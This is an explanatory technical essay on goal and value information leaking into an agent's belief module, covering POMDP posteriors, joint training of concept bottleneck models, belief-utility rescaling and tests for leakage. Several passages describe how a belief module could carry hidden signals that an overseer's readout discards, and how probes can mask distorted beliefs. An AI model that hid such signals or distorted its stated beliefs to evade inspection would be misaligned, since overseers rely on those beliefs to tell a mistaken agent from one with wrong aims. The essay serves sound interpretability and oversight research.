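# Leakage of goal and value information into an agent's belief module

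## What a belief module is and what counts as leakage into it

Some artificial agents consist of two parts. The belief module holds the agent's estimate of the state of the world, and nothing about what the agent wants or plans. The decision module uses that estimate to compute either the value of each available action or the action itself. Engineers like such divisions because they can replace one part and keep the rest. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) lists this advantage among the reasons for modular design. A module that held only beliefs would also let people who supervise an agent inspect the estimate it acts on separately from its aims.

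Designing an agent with a separate belief module does not guarantee that the module stays separate from the rest of the agent. If both parts learn together from reward, information about goals, values or intended actions can enter the belief module even though the design assigns it elsewhere. Leakage here means that the belief module's output, or the mapping that produces it, contains information about goals, values or actions that the evidence about the world does not account for. This last condition matters because an observer can already infer much about what a sensible agent will do next from an accurate estimate of the world.

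### Acting on a posterior

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions and a set of observations. A transition rule T gives the probability of each next state after an action, an observation rule O gives the probability of each observation in a given state, and a reward function R assigns a reward to what happens. A starting distribution over states and a discount on later rewards complete the definition. The agent has access only to its history of observations and actions, not to the state itself.

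A robot is in a corridor with a room on either side. Its charger is equally likely to be in room A or room B, and the robot cannot see into either. It has a receiver for the charger's beacon, which points to the correct room 80% of the time. After one reading of "A", Bayes' rule gives the probability of room A as (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second "A" raises it to about 0.94. If the second reading is "B" instead, the probability returns to 0.5.

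These numbers are the exact posterior: the probability distribution over world states that Bayes' rule gives for the agent's observations and past actions. An agent can compute it step by step without storing the history. For a finite set of states, the update that Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out turns an old belief b into a new belief b′ after action a and observation o′:

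b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by the same expression summed over all s′.

The sum predicts the current state, and the factor in front updates that prediction with the new observation. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a cleaner moves the charger to the other room between readings. The prediction step then lowers the robot's probability that the charger is in room A from 0.8 to 0.74, and a second "A" reading raises it to 0.92, rather than the 0.94 it would reach if the charger never moved.

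In the version without the cleaner, the readings "A, B", the readings "B, A" and no readings at all leave the robot with the same posterior, 0.5, and the differences between those histories could not help it. More generally, the posterior is a sufficient statistic for the history, a result that *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) attributes to Åström (1965). An agent that keeps only the posterior can still act optimally, so one can write the value of an action and the best policy as functions of the posterior alone.

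Suppose that entering the correct room is worth 10, entering the wrong one is worth −10 because the battery runs flat, and calling a member of staff is worth 4 wherever the charger is. If b is the probability that the charger is in room A, the expected value is 20b − 10 for entering A, 10 − 20b for entering B, and 4 for calling. The best policy is to enter A when b is above 0.7, enter B when b is below 0.3, and call in between. The expected value of the best action, plotted against b, is the maximum of three straight lines. This is a simple example of the piecewise linear and convex shape that *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes.

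Reward appears in those three lines but not in the belief update, which uses only T and O. If the penalty for a flat battery increases, the thresholds move, but one "A" reading still gives b = 0.8. This separation makes two modules possible in principle. It also means that action information in a belief module is not leakage by itself. Anyone who knows the payoffs can work out from b = 0.8 that the robot will enter room A, and past actions belong in the estimate because T depends on them.

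### Where the training signal flows

A neural network can have the division built in. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained simulated agents to steer to a target that vanished after 300 milliseconds, using noisy cues about their own motion. Their modular design sends the inputs through a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, and then through a network with no memory. Tracking a position takes memory, so only the recurrent network can compute the belief. This is an enforced boundary, meaning that the architecture, rather than training alone, limits what a module can compute or receive.

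The boundary between the recurrent and memoryless parts is firmer in the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, than in the actor, the network that picks the action. Zhang and colleagues fed the current action only to the critic's memoryless part, so that the recurrent part could not compute the action's value accurately. They had no straightforward equivalent for the actor, where both parts may help compute the choice. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a narrower interface, in which the policy and value computations read one statistic for location and one for uncertainty instead of the network's raw hidden state. This limits how much information can pass, but whether the second statistic actually measures uncertainty depends on training.

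*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the clearest account of the training options, using image classifiers. These networks predict human-specified concepts from an image, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and then predict a target, such as the severity of arthritis, from the concepts alone. The training schemes carry over to agents, with the belief module replacing the concept predictor and the decision module replacing the target predictor. The paper uses the word "independent" for what the table lists as separate training.

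| Training | What the belief module learns from | What the decision module takes as input while learning | Does task error change the belief module? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | True states | True states | No |
| Sequential | True states, before the decision module starts | Outputs of the finished belief module | No |
| Joint | True states and the task error | Outputs of the belief module as it changes | Yes |

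If the robot enters the wrong room, separate or sequential training changes only the decision module, which adjusts its thresholds. Joint optimisation also changes the belief module. The training procedure multiplies the effect of b on the task error by the effect of each belief-module weight on b, and adjusts the weights accordingly. This shifts b towards whatever value would have produced more reward, which need not be the true one. Koh and colleagues minimise the task error plus λ times the concept error, so λ sets how much concept error counts relative to task error. A very large λ amounts to sequential training, while a λ near zero makes the concept labels irrelevant. Designers can also train both modules at once under a stop-gradient, which prevents one module's error signal from changing the other module's weights.

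Joint training is attractive because the two parts can adapt to each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that separate training creates a mismatch, because the second stage learns on true labels and then has to work with predicted ones. In the charger robot, for example, a decision module trained only on b = 0 and b = 1 would never have learnt when to call for staff. Sequential training avoids this mismatch and, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) argues, still gives the first stage no incentive to learn about the target.

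Many reinforcement-learning agents have no labels for the true state and learn only from reward. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents this way, with no explicit objective for the belief. Something close to the posterior can still emerge. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in a maze much like the charger problem, where a corridor ends in a fork, the treasure lies up or down, and only the first observation indicates which. They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the exact posterior, which measures how many bits each gives about the other. In a corridor of length 50, the posterior carries about 6.67 bits under the optimal policy. The best networks reached roughly 6.5, and none with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. This is good evidence that the hidden state contained the posterior, but little evidence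 about what else it contained, since a hidden state that held both the posterior and a plan would score just as high.

### Selection, distortion and extra encoding

Leakage can take three forms, and they do very different amounts of harm.

Selection means the goal determines which facts the belief module represents, but the module still represents those facts accurately. Suppose the robot's sensors also give hints about whether the window in each room is open. A robot trained only to charge itself doesn't need to know about windows, so its belief module may not represent them. If the same hardware were trained to shut windows before rain, its belief module would represent the windows but not the charger. Someone who saw only which facts each module represents could guess the robot's job, even though the charging robot's estimate of 0.8 for room A is still correct.

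Any system of limited size has to select what its beliefs represent. A full posterior over thirty yes-or-no facts assigns a probability to each of 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion numbers. Planning with such beliefs is harder still. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that exact planning is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon (no known method does it efficiently in general) and undecidable over an infinite one. *QMDP-Net* (2017) presents a network with a built-in planning algorithm and suggests that training it end to end may have the benefit of producing a much smaller abstract state space to plan over.

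Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the hidden state came to carry more information about the relevant part of the posterior and less about the irrelevant part, and both trends continued long after the policy was optimal. This filtering was incomplete. With four added variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze, because they had much more entropy to begin with.

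The added variables were also independent of everything else by construction, so dropping them could not worsen the estimates of the remaining variables. In real environments, variables are often related. If an open window meant that the cleaner had been in, and the cleaner moves chargers, a robot that ignored windows would lose evidence about where its charger is.

Distortion occurs when the goal shifts the stated probability of a fact away from the exact posterior. Suppose room A has a staircase, so that entering it wrongly now costs 30. Entering A is then worth 40b − 30, and the robot should do it only when b exceeds 0.85. After one "A" reading, which supports a probability of 0.8, it should call for staff. We could get this behaviour by raising the threshold in the decision module, or by leaving the threshold at 0.7 and having the belief module output 0.6 instead of 0.8. Both methods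 lead to the correct actions and the same reward, as long as the output after two "A" readings still exceeds 0.7. But the 0.6 is false as a statement about where the charger is, because the caution has moved from the decision module into the belief.

In extra encoding, the belief module's output carries value or action information in details that its stated meaning does not cover. Suppose the module outputs a score for each room and everyone agrees to read the scores as proportions. Scores of 8 and 2 mean a probability of 0.8 for room A, and so do scores of 80 and 20. Because the overall size of the scores doesn't affect the probabilities, joint training could turn it into a signal to the decision module that the robot should enter now rather than wait for another reading. An overseer who converts the scores to probabilities would get the correct probabilities but miss the signal, because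 the conversion discards the overall size.

Whether a case is distortion or extra encoding can depend on the readout, which is whatever an overseer uses to turn the module's output into a statement about the world. Suppose the correct probability is 0.8 and the module outputs 0.79 or 0.81 to signal different plans. A readout with one decimal gives 0.8 for both, so the signal is only extra encoding, while a readout with two decimals gives slightly wrong probabilities, which is distortion. Outputs can contain spare detail even when no task signal reached the module. In one demonstration in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a second stage reached 95.9% accuracy from the graded outputs of a concept predictor trained beforehand, on a task where random guessing would give 60%. Blocking the task signal removes the incentive to encode extra information in the spare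 detail, but that detail can still carry information.

### Goals in the input and goals in the weights

An agent can receive its goal in two ways, and they call for different tests. Staff might tell the robot each morning whether to be cautious or quick. Such a goal is an input and can vary from episode to episode. The test is then simple: replay the same observations and actions, switch the instruction, and compare the belief module's outputs. The exact posterior has not changed, so a difference is leakage. (The instruction must not itself be evidence. If staff say "quick" only on days when the charger is in room B, the posterior ought to move.)

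With this kind of goal, designers can also try to enforce a boundary by withholding the instruction from the belief module. They have to do this deliberately, since the input to modular networks often includes task information, as Salatiello observes. Even then, the robot's past actions, which the belief module needs for its prediction step, can still reveal something about the instruction. For example, a robot that has hesitated twice at a door has probably been told to be cautious.

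If the payoffs of 10, −10 and 4 stay the same throughout training, no input contains them, and anything the agent has learned about them is stored in its weights. An investigator therefore can't test for leakage by switching or withholding an instruction. If the environment is simple enough to compute the exact posterior, the investigator can compare the module's output with it. Otherwise, the investigator can train several copies of the agent under different rewards and run them all on the same histories. The histories need to be the same because agents with different rewards go to different places and would otherwise see different evidence. Copies that share a reward but start from different random weights will also disagree somewhat, so only disagreement beyond that level suggests an effect of the goal.

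The navigation task of Zhang and colleagues contains both kinds. The target's position changed from trial to trial and the agent observed it, while the rule that rewarded stopping within 65 centimetres of the target never changed. The target's position was also part of the state of the world, so a good belief module had to hold it, and finding it there would not be evidence of leakage.

### Reading beliefs apart from goals

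When a module's output has no agreed meaning, investigators often use a probe, which is a small model, frequently a linear one, trained to predict a variable from a network's internal activations. They record activations in situations where they know the variable's value, fit the probe, and test it on fresh cases. Success shows that the information is present and recoverable, but not that the decision module uses it. Nor can a probe test for information about a reward rule that never varied. Probes can also be inaccurate. On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues found an average error of 9.3% when linear probes read attributes such as wing colour from an ordinary network, compared with 3.4% for the outputs of a separately trained concept layer. An overseer hopes to use a probe, or any other readout, to tell a mistaken agent from one with the wrong aims. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents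 in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) gives a small example. The auditors compare the player that a separately kept belief marks as the best target with the player the language model actually targets, and inspect the mismatches once the game has revealed the truth. Targeting a player whom the agent's own beliefs clear is suspicious, but only if those beliefs were not altered to fit the choice.

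## What theory says training can and cannot separate

Training for reward won't necessarily produce an agent that computes the exact posterior and then acts on it, even though such an agent can do as well as any other. Many other pairs of belief and policy modules earn exactly the same reward, and in most of them the belief module's output is not the posterior.

### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

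Suppose an agent gives each state s the probability b(s), and action a has utility u(s, a) in that state. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, Σₛ b(s)u(s, a). Now take any positive weight w(s) for each state and change both modules:

b′(s) = b(s)w(s) / Z, where Z = Σₛ b(s)w(s)

u′(s, a) = u(s, a) / w(s)

The weights cancel in the product b′(s)u′(s, a), so the new expected utility of each action is the old one divided by Z. Since Z is positive and the same for every action, the ranking of the actions does not change.

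Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.3, and w is 3 for rain and 1 for dry weather. The weighted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and dividing each by their sum, 1.6, gives rescaled probabilities of about 0.56 and 0.44.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
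| Rescaled probability | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | |
| Umbrella, rescaled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No umbrella, rescaled | 0 | 4 | 1.75 |

Both agents take the umbrella, but the readout is 30% for the original agent and 56.25% for the rescaled one. They also make the same choice for every other forecast, because the original agent takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%, the rescaled agent takes it when its stated chance is above 50%, and the rescaling turns 25% into 50%.

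The error is hard to notice from the belief module's updates alone. Rescaling multiplies the odds of rain by 3, and evidence also multiplies odds. If dark clouds are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, seeing them moves the true odds from 3:7 to 6:7 and the rescaled odds from 9:7 to 18:7. As long as the state itself doesn't change, the rescaled module responds to evidence exactly as an accurate module with a higher prior for rain would. An overseer who checks only the updates will miss the error, but comparing the forecasts with the weather will reveal it, because it rains on only 30% of the days when the module's output is 56.25%.

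In finance, traders price derivatives with risk-neutral probabilities, which deliberately weight each outcome by how much an extra unit of money is worth in that outcome. Reward-weighted dynamics models are also deliberately trained with a value-based weight, which counts prediction errors more heavily where they matter for reward.

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an example with two people. April thinks a research programme has a 10% chance of success and that success would be worth 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% and the value at 100 trillion lives. Both arrive at 1 billion expected lives and make the same funding decisions, although April got there by changing her mind about a fact and Autumn about morality.

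### Recoding the interface

Rescaling assumes that the decision module computes an expected utility. A neural network can compute many other things, so training constrains the modules even less. Let B be the belief module, D the decision module and f any invertible function. If we replace B with a module that outputs f(B(h)) for each history h, and D with a module that applies the inverse of f and then does what D did, the agent computes the same function as before. Any loss that depends only on its actions or value estimates is therefore unchanged. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* plots several transformations of a probability p, including 9p + 1, which produces a scale from 1 to 10. A decision module can adapt to that scale as easily as to a belief module that outputs the chance of dry weather under the label "rain", because the loss doesn't depend on the label.

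The decision module must be able to compute a recoding's inverse. A linear module can undo 9p + 1 but not the curve that turns 30% into 56.25%. Also, if a recoding squeezed all forecasts into the range from 0.500 to 0.501, a little noise in the interface would make them indistinguishable. Restricting the decision module, or the precision of its input, therefore reduces the number of recodings that leave the agent's performance unchanged.

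If the agent has only one decision to make, the code need not even be invertible. The belief module could output 1 whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25% and 0 otherwise, and the agent would lose no reward. On a day with a 30% chance of rain, the readout would be 100%. The belief module's output would already be the umbrella decision, and the decision module would only pass it on.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

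Economists and philosophers met the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function represents their beliefs, and their utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with a bet. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails presumably thinks heads is more likely.

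That seems to contradict the umbrella example, but the inference from bets works only if the prize is worth the same in both states. Savage's axiom of State Neutrality requires only that the *order* of outcomes be the same in every state, not that their utilities be the same size. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probability is unique only under an implicit assumption that an act with the same outcome in every state also has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the rescaled agent fits the same bets just as well, with a higher probability of rain and a prize worth a third as much when it rains. Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives a version of Savage's framework in which utility depends on events and the probabilities are not unique.

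The assumption can fail in ordinary situations. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win but would find the victory so disastrous that money would no longer matter to her. Her bets would be a very poor guide to the election. His main case comes from letters between Robert Aumann and Savage. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist lets Mr. Smith bet on the outcome to learn what he thinks of her chances.

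In one variation, Smith believes his wife has an even chance of living, but as a widower he would value money by the square root of the amount rather than in proportion to it. With 100 at stake, he would rather bet on some event of probability 0.1 in which she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With 9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). These bets contradict each other about which event is likelier, so the decision theorist can see that something is wrong. If every unit of money would instead be worth half as much to him as a widower, his bets are consistent, but they imply a one-in-three chance of death although he believes it is one in two. A goal that rescales a belief evenly is therefore harder to detect from the agent's bets than one that affects it in a complicated way.

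*Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (Drèze, 2018) explains that in standard models, decisions depend only on the product of a state's probability and the scale of utility in that state. It discusses ways to separate the two factors using actions and observations. The umbrella example shows why actions can help. Suppose a machine could raise the chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.5. An agent with an umbrella and the original utilities would gain from the machine, since its expected utility would rise from 3.2 to 4. For the rescaled agent, the umbrella is worth 2 in either weather, so the machine is worth nothing. Z cancels only if actions leave the probabilities of the states unchanged, and using the machine changes them. The machine separates the two agents only if the rescaled agent keeps computing expected utilities from b′ and u′.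 A flexible decision module could still convert b′ back to b first.

Another remedy is to use more than a person's choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires these to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that this system doesn't guarantee a unique subjective probability, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities. It finds that a system Karni and Schmeidler designed in 1981 does guarantee one. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences beyond those that choices reveal.

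With a two-module agent, an investigator can actually run the hypothetical exercise by feeding made-up forecasts into the decision module and watching what it does. The rescaled agent switches to the umbrella at 50%. This exposes the recoding only if the investigator knows that the true payoffs imply 25%. Otherwise, the same result could also come from an agent that has an accurate belief module and doesn't much mind getting wet.

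### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Richard Jeffrey's theory drops Savage's division into states, acts and outcomes. It has only propositions, and each of them has both a probability and a desirability, so "it rains" has a desirability too. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by how probable each is given the proposition. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a representation of this kind, but not a unique one. If P is the probability and V the desirability, on a scale where a necessary truth has V = 0, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the family of equally good alternatives:

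P_λ(x) = P(x)(1 + λV(x))

V_λ(x) = V(x)(1 + λ) / (1 + λV(x))

Here λ is a number between limits set by the highest and lowest desirabilities. Suppose dry weather has probability 0.7 and desirability 0.3, and rain has probability 0.3 and desirability −0.7, so that the average desirability is zero. With λ = 0.5, the probability of rain becomes 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and its desirability falls to about −1.6. Rain is now less likely and less desirable, but the new pair of functions represents the same preferences as before. Such a change can even reverse which of two propositions is more probable.

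This transformation is more relevant to leakage than general rescaling because the weight on each probability depends on desirability. A positive λ raises the probability of good news, which is roughly wishful thinking, and a negative λ raises the probability of bad news. The transformation also leaves much less freedom, with one number to choose instead of a weight for every state, because Jeffrey's agent has preferences about the weather as well as about umbrellas. In the table, the original agent would rather learn "rain, and I have my umbrella" than "dry, and I have my umbrella" (6 against 2), while the rescaled agent is indifferent between them. An agent that only chooses actions never has to express that preference.

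If desirability has no upper or lower bound, any nonzero λ would make some probability negative, so the probability function is unique. James Joyce's remedy is to add judgments about which of two propositions is more likely, as separate data with their own axioms. This is of little use to economists who want to derive beliefs from preferences alone, but an engineer can easily adopt it, because training a belief module on true states or observed outcomes adds information about beliefs that doesn't come from preferences.

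One objection to inferring beliefs from such theorems is that a probability function can describe someone's preferences without matching their actual degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of this objection to Hampton, to Zynda, and to Meacham and Weisberg. For a person, then, b and b′ might just be two descriptions of the same mind. But a modular agent's belief module outputs one of them, and an overseer who takes that output at face value will be right or wrong about the chance of rain.

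### What other training signals pin down

Suppose the designers know the utilities and build them into a decision module that training cannot change. The module takes the umbrella when the stated chance of rain exceeds 25%. The exact posterior is now among the best outputs, but it is not the only one, because 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same action and the same reward. Choices show only which side of a threshold a belief is on. A richer set of actions, such as bets at many different odds, adds thresholds and narrows the range of beliefs that lead to the same choices.

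Regression on returns is stricter because the agent has to predict how much reward an action will bring. If the utilities are known and fixed, the predicted return of the umbrella is 2 + 4p, where p is the stated chance of rain, so the prediction is right on average only if p is right. With more states, the values of the available actions have to differ in enough independent ways to determine all the probabilities.

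This guarantee disappears if the decision module learns its utilities. Rescaling with w = 3 no longer works for a module that averages its utilities, because the predicted values would be 2 and 1.75 instead of 3.2 and 2.8. But if the belief module outputs 0.1 + 0.8p instead of p, so that 30% becomes 34%, the decision module can compensate. It can use utilities of 6.5 and 1.5 for taking the umbrella in rain and dry weather, and −0.5 and 4.5 for going without. The predicted returns are then 3.2 and 2.8 again, and they are also correct for every other forecast. A more flexible decision module could compensate for many more distortions.

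Training on many goals has a similar limit. If the belief module doesn't receive the goal and the decision module applies known utilities for each one, every new goal adds thresholds, and with enough goals only the exact posterior satisfies them all. But if the decision module learns how to serve each goal, the belief module can still use an arbitrary code, because the decision module can apply one inverse function for every goal. Many goals do still force the belief module to keep information that a single goal would let it discard. For example, it can't output only a yes or no about the umbrella, because deciding whether to water the garden requires a different threshold.

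A loss that scores forecasts against outcomes fixes the scale directly. Under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected loss from stating q when the true chance is p equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This has a single minimum at q = p, whatever the decision module does. In the umbrella example, stating 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 0.5625 raises it to about 0.28. This is the strongest of the four signals, but it applies only to variables that someone scores and whose outcomes become known. The penalty for small deviations is also very small. Stating 0.31 instead of 0.30 to pass a hint to the decision module adds only 0.0001 to the expected loss.

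### From possible distortion to actual distortion

The argument shows that reward alone doesn't penalise distorted beliefs, not that training produces them. If a solution with accurate beliefs and one with distorted beliefs earn the same reward, reward doesn't favour either. Which one an agent ends up with then depends on other things, such as the starting weights, the relative learning speeds of the two modules and any bias in the training method towards simple solutions.

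Joint training pushes the belief module towards distorted forecasts when the decision module is wrong and cannot fully correct itself. Suppose the decision threshold is stuck at 50% while the rewards imply 25%. An accurate forecast of 30% then leads the agent to leave the umbrella at home, which lowers its expected reward from 3.2 to 2.8. Joint training can recover the difference only by teaching the belief module to overstate the chance of rain. If the threshold can move as well, the error signal will typically change both modules, and learning may stop once their errors cancel, with the threshold still too high and the forecasts still overstating the chance of rain. Some distortion is therefore plausible under joint training, particularly early on or with a rigid decision module, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is in practice.

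### Why finding value in a belief module proves little

If a probe can predict the value of the agent's situation from the belief module's activations, that does not establish leakage. Optimal value is a function of the exact posterior, so a probe can also predict it from a module with no leakage. In the umbrella example, the best achievable value is the larger of 2 + 4p and 4 − 4p, which depends only on p.

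Restricting the probe to a linear function doesn't solve the problem. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line in p accounts for about 82% of the variance in optimal value. The rest comes from the bend at 25%, and a linear probe could fit much of that too in a large network whose activations contain various curved functions of p.

A better test builds on switching the goal over fixed histories, and checks whether the belief module's output reveals anything about the goal beyond what the posterior reveals. The experimenter draws the goal at random, independently of the weather, and fits two predictors of the goal, one from the exact posterior alone and one from the posterior together with the module's output. If the second predictor does better on fresh cases, the output carries goal information that the evidence about the world cannot explain. The amount of this information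 is the conditional mutual information I(M; G | B), the number of bits that the output M gives about the goal G once the posterior B is known. Similar mutual-information measures exist for concept bottlenecks.

The predictors should predict the goal itself, not value. If the investigator's posterior is approximate, as it often will be, a module with a better estimate would help predict value even without leakage, but it would not help predict a goal chosen by coin toss.

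This test misses a distortion that is the same under every goal. If the module always triples the odds of rain, its output is a function of the posterior and contains nothing further about the goal, yet every forecast is wrong. Comparing copies with different rewards can reveal whether reward caused such an error, and the comparison is cleaner if all the copies train on the same recorded data. Suppose going without an umbrella in the rain earns −10 in one copy's training and 0 in the other's. The penalty lowers the threshold for taking the umbrella from 25% to about 11%, but the evidence about the weather is identical. If the first copy forecasts a higher probability of rain, and the gap is larger than copies usually show, the reward has changed the beliefs. Testing several penalties of increasing size makes the case stronger, because a real effect should grow with the penalty.

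The readout has to stay fixed for this comparison. If the investigator trains a new probe for each copy, using the true weather as labels, the probe will learn to map 56.25% back to 30%, and both copies will look accurate. Such a probe can't show whether the module's stated forecasts are correct, because it corrects their errors.

### States that arise from goals

All the tests above assume that the state of the world can be described independently of anyone's goals. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) rejects that assumption for cognitive agents. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, and someone who is cold sorts the same objects by whether they give off heat. The paper argues that an agent's states are categories like these, which come from its goals.

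Their formal version defines an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of experiences. The goal groups equally good distributions into classes, which are the agent's "telic" states. For a traveller who cares only about arriving dry, walking through rain with an umbrella and walking through sunshine without one belong to the same telic state. If the traveller also dislikes carrying things, the two walks belong to different states.

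Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, trace the idea to the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. They also criticise standard reinforcement learning for putting description before evaluation, since designers define the state without reference to reward but define reward as a function of the state. In their alternative, description and evaluation emerge together from the goal. For example, a person crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while the same person hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are free.

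The evidence so far is thin. In the 2024 paper, Amir and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. They fitted a goal to each rat, consisting of weights for larger amounts, shorter delays and one side over the other. The fitted weights for amount and delay were larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but random choice is an easy baseline to beat. One rat's reaction times were correlated with its telic state and had no consistent relation to the trial number. But the telic state in this analysis is also a running score of how well things have gone, so a conventional agent that kept its description of the wells separate from a tally of its rewards could show the same correlation.

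An agent that works this way is the extreme case of selection. It would be impossible to separate what the state is from what the state is worth, because worth defines the state. An overseer who inspected the dry traveller's telic state could not tell whether it was raining. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping discards information and may not be optimal in the Bayesian sense.

The theory still leaves a boundary between beliefs and goals. To work out how likely each experience is, the agent needs a model of which observations follow which actions. Amir and colleagues assume that this model is fixed and leave aside how the agent acquires it. The chance of rain belongs in this model, and the theory gives no reason why a goal should change it. So a designer who wants beliefs that people can inspect separately should put the boundary around the model of the environment, before the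 agent groups experiences into states. A label attached to a telic state would be a poor substitute, because it could become inaccurate as soon as the goal changed, even if the world hadn't.

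## Experiments with concept bottlenecks

To measure how much distortion and extra encoding training produces, researchers need a module whose correct outputs they know. Concept bottleneck models contain such a module, the concept predictor, which stands in for the belief module. A label predictor stands in for the decision module. In the bird dataset CUB, for example, the input is a photograph, the concepts are attributes such as black wings, and the task label is one of 200 species.

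Concept bottlenecks are the best-measured analogue of a belief module because their training data contain labels for the intermediate output as well as the final one. Researchers can therefore compare the information in a concept score with the information in the true concept, under different training schemes. But the labels are imperfect. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers and found that 72 used the CUB dataset, whose annotations they describe as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. They built synthetic datasets with known labelling rules so that researchers can tell faults in a model from faults in its data.

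The analogy with an agent's belief module fails in several ways. Concept predictors learn from labels, which many reinforcement-learning agents lack. They take no actions, so their errors don't change what they observe next, and they receive no reward. The second module predicts a fact about the world, such as a bird's species, whereas an agent's best action also depends on payoffs. The experiments can therefore show whether joint training moves information that the second module needs into the first module's outputs, but not whether an agent's aims bias its beliefs. Typed decision models, which Skirzyński and colleagues count as concept bottlenecks, are closer to agents. In these systems, a language model answers fixed questions, and a developer's rule maps the answers to an action, such as allowing or blocking an agent's next step.

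### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and Y the task label. A useful concept tells us something about the label, so a good score should too. Task leakage occurs when the score tells us more than the concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into a measure by subtracting the right-hand side from the left and dividing by the entropy of Y. The result lies between 0 and 1, with negative differences set to 0. Inter-concept leakage occurs when two scores share more information than the two true concepts do:

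I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))

Birds with black wings often have black tails, for example, so the two scores should be related. Only the excess counts as leakage.

Both measures use true labels as the baseline, but an agent's belief module should be compared with the exact posterior wherever it is available, because probabilities legitimately carry information that yes-or-no facts do not. Suppose a photograph shows a bird's tail clearly but hides its wings, half of birds have black tails, and wings match tails in 80% of birds. The exact posterior for black wings is then 0.8 if the tail is black and 0.2 if it isn't. That number reveals the tail's colour with certainty, which is 1 bit of information, while the true wing colour gives only 0.28 bits about the tail. If the task is to predict tail colour, a wing score equal to the exact posterior therefore shows a large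 amount of "task leakage" on these measures.

### How a score comes to carry the answer

Parisini and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with a small synthetic task. A network receives seven numbers, predicts two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and then predicts y = c₁ OR c₂. The label predictor is linear, which is enough to compute OR, so the network can solve the task perfectly without leakage.

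Suppose the concepts are independent and each is true half the time. Then y is 1 in three cases out of four, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning c₁ provides 0.31 of those bits, because y must be 1 when c₁ = 1 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when c₁ = 0. A faithful score for c₁ therefore carries about 38% of the information about y. If the score carried all of the information about y, its task leakage would be about 0.62.

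Joint training pushes the score for c₁ up when c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 1. In this case y is 1, and the label predictor gives c₁ a positive weight because c₁ = 1 also implies y = 1, so raising the c₁ score reduces the task error. The concept error pushes the score back towards 0, more strongly when its weight λ is larger. Suppose that, with c₁ false, its score ends up at 0.3 when c₂ is true and 0.02 when c₂ is false. Both scores are below 0.5, so a yes-or-no readout is correct each time, but the label predictor can distinguish the two cases from the c₁ score alone.

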